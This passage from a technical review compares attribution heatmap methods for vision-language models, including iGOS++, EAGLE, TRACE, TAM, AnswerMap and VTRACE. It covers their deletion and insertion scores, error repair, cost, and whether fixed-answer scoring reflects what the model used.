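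iGOS++ may also have done poorly because it optimised its mask for the wrong words. Xing and colleagues' selection rule ignores the first token of the reply, which suits their open questions. But if Chen and colleagues kept the answer choices, that token may have contained the whole answer. This can't fully explain the poor results, since iGOS++ also did poorly on captions, where the first word is usually just "A".

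#### The same problem with classifiers

iGOS++ scores low on image classification as well as on generated text. Gu and colleagues tested it on ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, using photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. It scored 0.484 for insertion and 0.356 for deletion, a difference of 0.128. Plain gradients did almost as well, with a difference of 0.091, and RISE did far better, with 0.374.

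In the original experiments on ResNet-50, a slightly smaller network, iGOS++ had a difference of 0.64 at 28 by 28 cells and RISE had one of 0.44 at full resolution. RISE did nearly as well in the new experiment, while iGOS++ lost four fifths of its score. The change of network is unlikely to explain this drop. More likely, something in the newer set-up, such as the settings, the filling or the division into 64 pieces, is particularly bad for iGOS++, and the same thing may be lowering its scores on VLMs.

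*PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a faster region search, also reports low scores for iGOS++ on COCO captions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, insertion is 0.535 and deletion 0.522, a difference of 0.013, compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.053. Greedy search also did worse than in their paper, with a difference of 0.193 instead of 0.241. The methods rank in the same order in both papers, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Hua Zhang is an author of all three papers on region search.

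Someone could settle the conflict fairly easily by running Xing and colleagues' code with their settings on the full MMVP benchmark, then scoring the same heatmaps under both sets of rules. Until then, the published tables are good evidence that EAGLE gets high deletion and insertion scores, but they don't reliably show how far behind iGOS++ is.

### The advantage of optimising the test

EAGLE benefits even more than iGOS++ from optimising the quantities that the tests measure. Suppose the answer has $n$ tokens, the picture has $N$ pieces, and $S_r$ contains the first $r$ pieces in the ranking. If the tests use the same pieces and filling as the search, then, apart from small differences at the ends of the curves,

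$$\frac{1}{nN} \sum_{r=1}^{N} F(S_r) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion} + 1$$

The insight scores add up to the area under the insertion curve, and the necessity scores to the area above the deletion curve. EAGLE therefore tries to maximise the test result itself. The adapted iGOS++ matches the test less closely because it optimises a single mask instead of a whole ranking.

The highest point on each curve shows one effect of this. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average highest probability was 0.758 for EAGLE and 0.724 for LLaVA-CAM. LLaVA-CAM's insertion curve ends with the full picture, so the full picture can't have scored more than 0.724 on average. EAGLE must have found incomplete pictures that made the caption more probable than the full picture did. Some may have left out distracting objects, but others may have exploited how the model reacts to unnatural pictures.

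EAGLE is probably less prone to such exploitation than a mask with hundreds of adjustable values, because it can only show or hide whole pieces. It also locates objects well without optimising for that, which is reassuring. However, SLICO's pieces tend to follow object edges, which makes it easier for the peak to fall inside an object's outline.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) removes or restores only the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the image and measures the change in the log-probability of object words. Stopping at 30% would reduce the influence of the most heavily altered pictures in the deletion test, but not EAGLE's advantage, because a greedy ranking puts the most effective pieces first. A fairer check would rank the pieces with one filling and test them with another, or rank them using one model and test them on another, as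 researchers have done with iGOS++ on classifiers.

### TRACE and masks of a fixed size

A greedy ranking doesn't always begin with the best small set. Suppose piece A alone gives the answer a probability of 0.5, while B and C give 0.1 separately but 0.9 together. A greedy search that scores only the visible pieces picks A first. If the limit is two pieces, it can then no longer reach the pair B and C.

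TRACE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches directly for a set of pieces of fixed size. For questions about objects, it shows the model 10 of the 64 pieces, and there are about 150 billion ways to choose them. TRACE samples 32 sets at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the seven that give the target answer the highest probability. It then makes the pieces in those seven sets more likely to appear in the next sample. After five rounds, it returns the best set it has tried. This takes about 160 forward passes, compared with more than 4,000 for a full greedy ranking.

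By default, TRACE scores only whether the visible pieces are sufficient for the model's answer. On POPE questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a ranking taken directly from TRACE had an insertion score of 0.891, close to the 0.931 of greedy search. But its deletion score was worse, at 0.685 compared with 0.371 for greedy search. The model apparently could often give the same answer without the pieces TRACE found.

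The pieces TRACE chooses also depend on how many it may use. In tests on a CLIP classifier, Gu and colleagues compared the best four pieces of an eight-piece set with the set TRACE found when limited to four. On average, the two sets shared 43% of their pieces. This is far more than chance, but it means a TRACE mask shows one set of pieces that works, not a fixed core of evidence that grows with the limit.

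### Correcting hallucinated objects

Both groups also tested whether hiding parts of a picture could correct a wrong answer. They took the RePOPE questions the model had got wrong, again with the correct answer as the target, and checked whether the model gave that answer for the altered picture.

For LLaVA-CAM, iGOS++ and greedy search, Gu and colleagues went through the whole ranking and counted an error as repaired if the answer became correct at any point, while TRACE had to succeed with its single mask. The table also gives the share of errors that each group could correct by hiding at most 10% of the pieces.

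| Model | Method | Hiding ≤10%, Chen | Hiding ≤10%, Gu | Any repair, Gu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | LLaVA-CAM | 42.2% | 37.8% | 69.6% |
| | iGOS++ | 37.6% | 35.6% | 72.6% |
| | Greedy search | 80.4% | 71.1% | 99.3% |
| | TRACE, one mask | – | – | 94.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 19.7% | 10.3% | 68.3% |
| | iGOS++ | 37.5% | 9.0% | 70.3% |
| | Greedy search | 77.5% | 67.0% | 99.3% |
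| | TRACE, one mask | – | – | 96.0% |

TRACE beat the two older methods even though they had many more chances to succeed in the final test. But TRACE had already tried up to 160 masks during its search and kept the one that made the correct answer most probable, so that mask would probably produce the correct answer in most cases. Greedy search corrected nearly every error when it was tested along its whole ranking.

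The rates of about 70% for LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ may be close to what chance would give. In Gu and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests on the RePOPE errors, iGOS++ had a difference of −0.015 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and −0.019 for LLaVA-1.5, so its rankings were no better than random. If the model falsely reports a snowboard, hiding most of the photograph is often enough to make it answer "No". A comparison with random masks of the same size is needed to show how many of TRACE's repairs depend on finding the right pieces.

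The figures for hiding at most 10% of the picture are more informative, because most of it stays visible. They support region search, but the two papers again disagree about iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5. It corrected 37.5% of the errors in one paper and 9.0% in the other.

None of these methods can correct a hallucination on its own, because the search must be given a target answer. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows that the model is wrong already has the right answer. The methods are mainly useful for finding what misled the model. Chen and colleagues give examples such as a reflective surface that Qwen2.5-VL mistook for a phone.

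### Time and memory

EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues describe as lightweight, uses less memory than iGOS++ and LLaVA-CAM but takes longer to run. Explaining each caption generated by Qwen2.5-VL-7B took EAGLE 436 seconds, compared with 63 for iGOS++ and 22 for LLaVA-CAM. EAGLE used 17.7 GB of memory, while iGOS++ used 96.9 GB and LLaVA-CAM 47.2 GB. The gradient methods need more memory because a backward pass uses intermediate values from every layer, which the program normally stores during the forward pass.

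Most of this memory can be saved with ordinary engineering. Gu and colleagues cut the peak memory of iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 93.9 to 18.9 GB, and that of LLaVA-CAM from 37.1 to 16.3 GB. They used gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them all. They also froze the model's weights, stored numbers in 16 bits, turned off the text-generation cache and limited image size. TRACE needed 13.4 GB, so its advantage over iGOS++ shrank from about 80 GB to 5.5 GB. All three methods then fitted on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

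Region search can also run faster. *PhaseWin* reduced the forward passes for a caption from between 2,900 and 4,200 to about 1,400 by not testing every remaining piece at each step. On their project page, Chen and colleagues report that stopping the search early and considering only some of the pieces at a time makes EAGLE about 20 times as fast while keeping the most important regions. At that rate, a caption that took 436 seconds would take about 22. TRACE took 22.3 seconds per question on LLaVA-1.5, and iGOS++ took 22.5.

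Speed and memory are therefore weak reasons to prefer one approach when the user can run the model locally. The access each approach needs to the model is a more lasting difference, because region search needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Chen and colleagues say that EAGLE also works on closed models such as GPT-5.2, where LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ can't run.

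## Whether a heatmap for generated text shows what the model used

LLaVA-CAM, the adapted iGOS++ and region search all explain the answer a model wrote for the original image. They change the image, or estimate the effect of changing it, and measure how probable the original words still are. The model might write something quite different for the changed image, so it isn't obvious that the original words still matter.

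### Is it valid to hold the answer fixed?

Li and colleagues, who developed the Token Activation Map (TAM), consider deletion and insertion tests invalid for generated text. In the supplement to their paper, they argue that masking part of a picture changes what the model writes, so some words vanish and the others follow a different context. A classifier's score for "dog" refers to the same category before and after masking, but a VLM's confidence in its seventh word isn't comparable if the first six have changed. They therefore measure plausibility instead, using the heatmap's overlap with outlined objects. They also think the tests take too much computation, because by their count every combination of token and region needs its own run.

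This is a good argument against comparing two texts written by the model word by word, but it doesn't apply to fixed-answer scoring, where the first six words stay the same. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words, including one it is unlikely to write. If it draws each token at random from its own probabilities, the probability of the old answer given the changed image is the chance that it would write that answer again. A fall from 0.30 to 0.003 means that it has become a hundred times less likely to do so. Similarly, the probability a classifier assigns to the original label is still informative after another label becomes more probable.

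Testing regions also takes less computation than Li and colleagues estimate. One forward pass scores every token in a fixed answer, so testing 64 regions on a 30-token answer takes 64 passes instead of 1,920.

Other researchers have since run such tests on TAM. *Saliency-R1* (2026) used 1,000 images from each of the three datasets on which Li and colleagues had measured overlap. It removed or restored up to 30% of the pixels and measured the average log-probability of the model's own answer, rescaled between its values for a blank image and the original image. The tests gave usable rankings of TAM, Grad-CAM and several other methods, although the paper was comparing them with its own method.

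Part of the objection still holds, because fixed-answer scoring can't separate a change of wording from a change of meaning. Suppose hiding a cushion makes a model write "couch" instead of "sofa". "Sofa" has become less probable, although the model still recognises the same piece of furniture. Measuring plausibility doesn't help, since a map can overlap perfectly with an object the model didn't use.

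### Letting the model answer again

A more direct test is to delete the highlighted region, ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. *AnswerMap* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, on questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers divided each picture into 64 cells, turned the eight highest-ranked cells grey and counted the changed answers. For comparison, they also deleted eight random cells. The questions came from TextVQA, where the answer is text in the picture, and GQA, which covers objects and their relations.

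| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| T-MM | 36.8% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| TAM | 33.2% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

Deleting TAM's region changed four times as many TextVQA answers as deleting a random region, so its maps contain information about what the model used. Its advantage on GQA was much smaller. T-MM, which combines attention with gradients, did well in this comparison but did far worse than a random ranking when Xing and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5. A method's results on one VLM are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. The comparison did not include LLaVA-CAM or iGOS++.

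AnswerMap, the method that did best, cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands. It gives the model one band at a time, with a yes-or-no question about whether the object is there. The value of each cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. If a row gets 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. This needs only 16 runs and no access to the model's internals, and the researchers also ran it on the closed model GPT-6-sol. Its main flaw is that two objects at opposite corners also produce high values in the two empty corners, because those cells share a row with one object and a column with the other.

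*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) ran a similar test on a VLM that has a separate component for finding relevant regions. Accuracy on the V* benchmark fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions this component attended to were masked, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were masked.

These tests measure whether the answer changes, which is what matters to a user. But they give a coarser result than a probability, and for a paragraph-long answer someone has to decide whether the meaning has changed. As with classifiers, a grey patch also makes the picture unlike those the model was trained on.

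One can replace an object with a different one instead of covering it with a grey patch. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built sets of photographs that are identical except for one small object. In one set, a woman in a street holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, and the model is asked what she is holding. Several models answered "smartphone" for all three. If a model ignores the object, its answers have the same distribution for every version, so its accuracies on the three versions add up to at most 1. If it also answers each version independently, its chance of getting all three right is at most $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%.

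Lin and colleagues use these sets to train and test models that zoom into pictures. They didn't test heatmaps, but the sets would work well for that. If the answer changes when the object changes, the object must have caused the change, so a heatmap that misses the object is wrong.

### Evidence that reaches a word through earlier words

Suppose a model is given a photograph and writes "the petals are yellow", then "so it is a daffodil". Hiding the petals could affect "daffodil" in two ways. The model might assign the word a lower probability even when "yellow" is still in the preceding text, or it might write a different colour and then name a different flower.

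The direct effect of hiding the petals is the change in the probability of "daffodil" when the earlier words stay as they were. The total effect also includes changes in those words. If $w$ stands for the earlier words, $y$ for the later one, $I$ for the original picture and $I'$ for the picture with the petals hidden, they are

$$\text{direct} = P(y \mid w, I) - P(y \mid w, I')$$

$$\text{total} = \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid I)\,P(y \mid w', I) - \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid I')\,P(y \mid w', I')$$

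where the sums run over everything the model might have written first. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it can only write "yellow" or "white":

| Probability | Original picture | Petals hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "daffodil" after "yellow" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "daffodil" after "white" | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The direct effect is $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$. With the original picture, the overall probability of "daffodil" is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$. With the petals hidden it is $0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.26$, so the total effect is 0.625. A heatmap for "daffodil" with the earlier words fixed would show the petals as almost irrelevant, although the model would usually name another flower when they are hidden.

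The adapted iGOS++ and region search both measure direct effects. Chen and colleagues, for example, define both of EAGLE's scores with the earlier words of the answer held fixed. LLaVA-CAM also estimates direct effects, because it uses gradients, which can't pass through the choice of a word. Tests that let the model answer again measure the total effect on the answer. TAM measures neither kind of effect, because it changes nothing.

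The problem is less serious for a heatmap of the whole answer. The petals have a large direct effect on "yellow", so they stand out if the target score includes that word. Someone who wants to know why the model concluded that the flower was a daffodil should therefore also explain the words it used to describe the flower.

#### Relays inside the model

A direct effect of the picture can still pass through the internal vectors that the model keeps for every earlier word. The model computes these vectors partly from the picture, so they change with the picture even if the words don't. The vectors for "yellow" might carry information about the flower's shape, which the model can then use to produce "daffodil". Methods that change the pixels include this route automatically, but a map of the attention from "daffodil" to the image misses it.

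VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, tries to follow such relays. It gives every pair of tokens a score, based on how much attention the later token pays to the earlier one and how well the information it receives matches the update to its own vector. It collects these scores in a matrix $W$, scales them so that the largest is 1, and adds up all the paths from one token to another:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \ldots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma W)^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

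Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ controls the weight of longer paths. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.04 from a patch of petal to "daffodil", 0.5 from the patch to "yellow", and 1 from "yellow" to "daffodil". The direct path contributes $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$, and the path through "yellow" contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.125$.

In one of the paper's examples, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct scores, 51st by the strongest path alone, and second by the sum of all paths.

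The researchers tested VTRACE on six benchmarks of visual reasoning with Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked only image tokens, the full method scored 0.631 for insertion and 0.327 for deletion. Without the relayed paths, the scores were 0.578 and 0.362. This is good evidence that relays through the internal vectors matter. But the researchers kept the whole response fixed, including the reasoning, so the test doesn't cover cases where a different picture would have changed the model's reasoning.

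### How long the image matters during an answer

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the daffodil example. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B scenes of coloured shapes and asked how many objects of one colour were in a certain quarter of the picture. While the model was reasoning, they blocked all further attention to the image but kept everything the model had already computed.

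Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours it needed lowered its accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect. The researchers also replaced the stored image vectors with those of a recoloured scene that had a different count. This shifted the model's answers towards the new count only when it was done before the model had written the colours.

The model may already have settled on an answer before it wrote the colours down, so writing them down may not be what made the difference. In another experiment, Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64 tokens of reasoning under two conditions. If the question's tokens could attend to the image, blocking the image from then on lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points, from 87% to 81%. If they couldn't, it lowered accuracy by 14 points, from 80% to 66%. The visible text was identical, so the model's reliance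 on the image also depended on what it had computed while reading the question.

For short answers without reasoning, stopping the answer from attending to the image had no measurable effect, as long as the question could attend to the image. The information from the image had apparently already passed into the text. This may be one reason attention maps did so poorly in the deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B.

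Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, studied longer answers by eight VLMs. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. To check whether this mattered, they deleted all the visual tokens from the model's memory at a certain point and let it write on freely. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on four benchmarks was:

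| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted at token 50 | At token 100 | At token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (logic) | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 68.0% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions) | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models depend on the image mainly at the start of an answer. The losses on LogicVista and WeMath when the image is deleted early are convincing, but the recovery when it is deleted at token 200 is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages include answers that had already ended by then, which the deletion could not affect. On HallusionBench, the answers of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only 109 tokens. The largest model in that family also lost four points on LogicVista when the image was deleted at token 300.

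If the image has little direct effect on the late words of a long answer, a heatmap for one of those words has little to explain.

### Words that don't depend on the image

Every token can have a heatmap, even one the model would have written without the picture. Li and colleagues show an example in which the raw maps for "with" and the full stop were brighter than the maps for the objects. TAM dims such maps by subtracting the heat of earlier words, but it doesn't measure whether the word depended on the picture.

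Methods that change the picture measure how much a token's probability changes in response, but rescaling the map for display hides the size of that change. A change of 0.001 in the probability of "of" can then appear as a bright spot. Selecting tokens beforehand removes many such maps. A simpler safeguard is to print the size of the change next to the heatmap, so readers can see whether there is anything to explain.

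Another check would be to randomise the model's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls this check necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have published it for classifiers and other vision models, but apparently not for heatmaps of a VLM's generated text.

The check could be revealing for VLMs because one could randomise the language model and leave the image encoder intact. If the heatmap still outlined the objects, it would reflect what the encoder detects, regardless of how the language model uses it. TAM seems most likely to fail, because it multiplies visual features by output weights, and the features may still contain the objects' outlines when the weights are random. Masks from iGOS++ would probably go blank, as they do with classifiers.

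The closest published controls change the picture instead of the weights. *AnswerMap* measured how often its map gave a higher value to the place where the model pointed than to a random place. On one set of object descriptions, where chance is 50%, the result was 82% with the right picture, 50% with a blank one and 48% with a picture from another question. The map therefore depends on the picture, but an edge detector's output does too, so this control can't replace a randomisation test.

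### Uses that the evidence supports

Heatmaps can help find a region that led the model to a wrong answer. *AnswerMap* tested this with questions about whether an object is in the picture. When the model wrongly answered "yes", deleting the highlighted region changed the answer in 69.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for a random region.

A model can find the right region and still misread it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the model's attention was on the right region but its text gave the wrong attribute. Lin and colleagues report that DeepEyes, a model that can zoom, enlarged a TV remote and still called it a smartphone. When they gave the model only the enlarged picture in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". Asking about the highlighted region separately is therefore an easy way to check whether the model can read it.

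In *AnswerMap*'s test on TextVQA, adding a close-up of the region to the original picture helped only somewhat more than adding a close-up of a random region. The first corrected half of the 42 wrong answers, and the second corrected 38% of them.

It is reasonable to compare models by how their answers change. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with better heatmaps also connects images and text better, but a map can look better because the method suits that model. Deletion tests can also be ambiguous. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 53.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's TextVQA answers but only 45.8% of those of a 30-billion-parameter version. The larger model may cope better with missing evidence, or the maps may be less accurate for it.

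A heatmap is a good first step in auditing a single answer. If deleting the highlighted region changes the answer and deleting random regions of the same size doesn't, the answer probably depended on that region. If the answer stays the same, the region may still have mattered, because the rest of the picture can contain the same evidence. Audits usually concern wrong answers, and iGOS++ is unreliable when a classifier is wrong. VTRACE still did fairly well on wrong answers, with an insertion score of 0.636 and a deletion score of 0.398, compared with 0.644 and 0.333 on correct ones.

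Little evidence supports using a heatmap to judge whether an answer is correct. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between the shape of attention maps and correctness in three VLMs. A classifier trained on 11 features of the maps told right answers from wrong ones only 52% to 55% of the time, close to guessing. In a separate test on a single type of model, a more elaborate classifier did better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time. That is still far too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.
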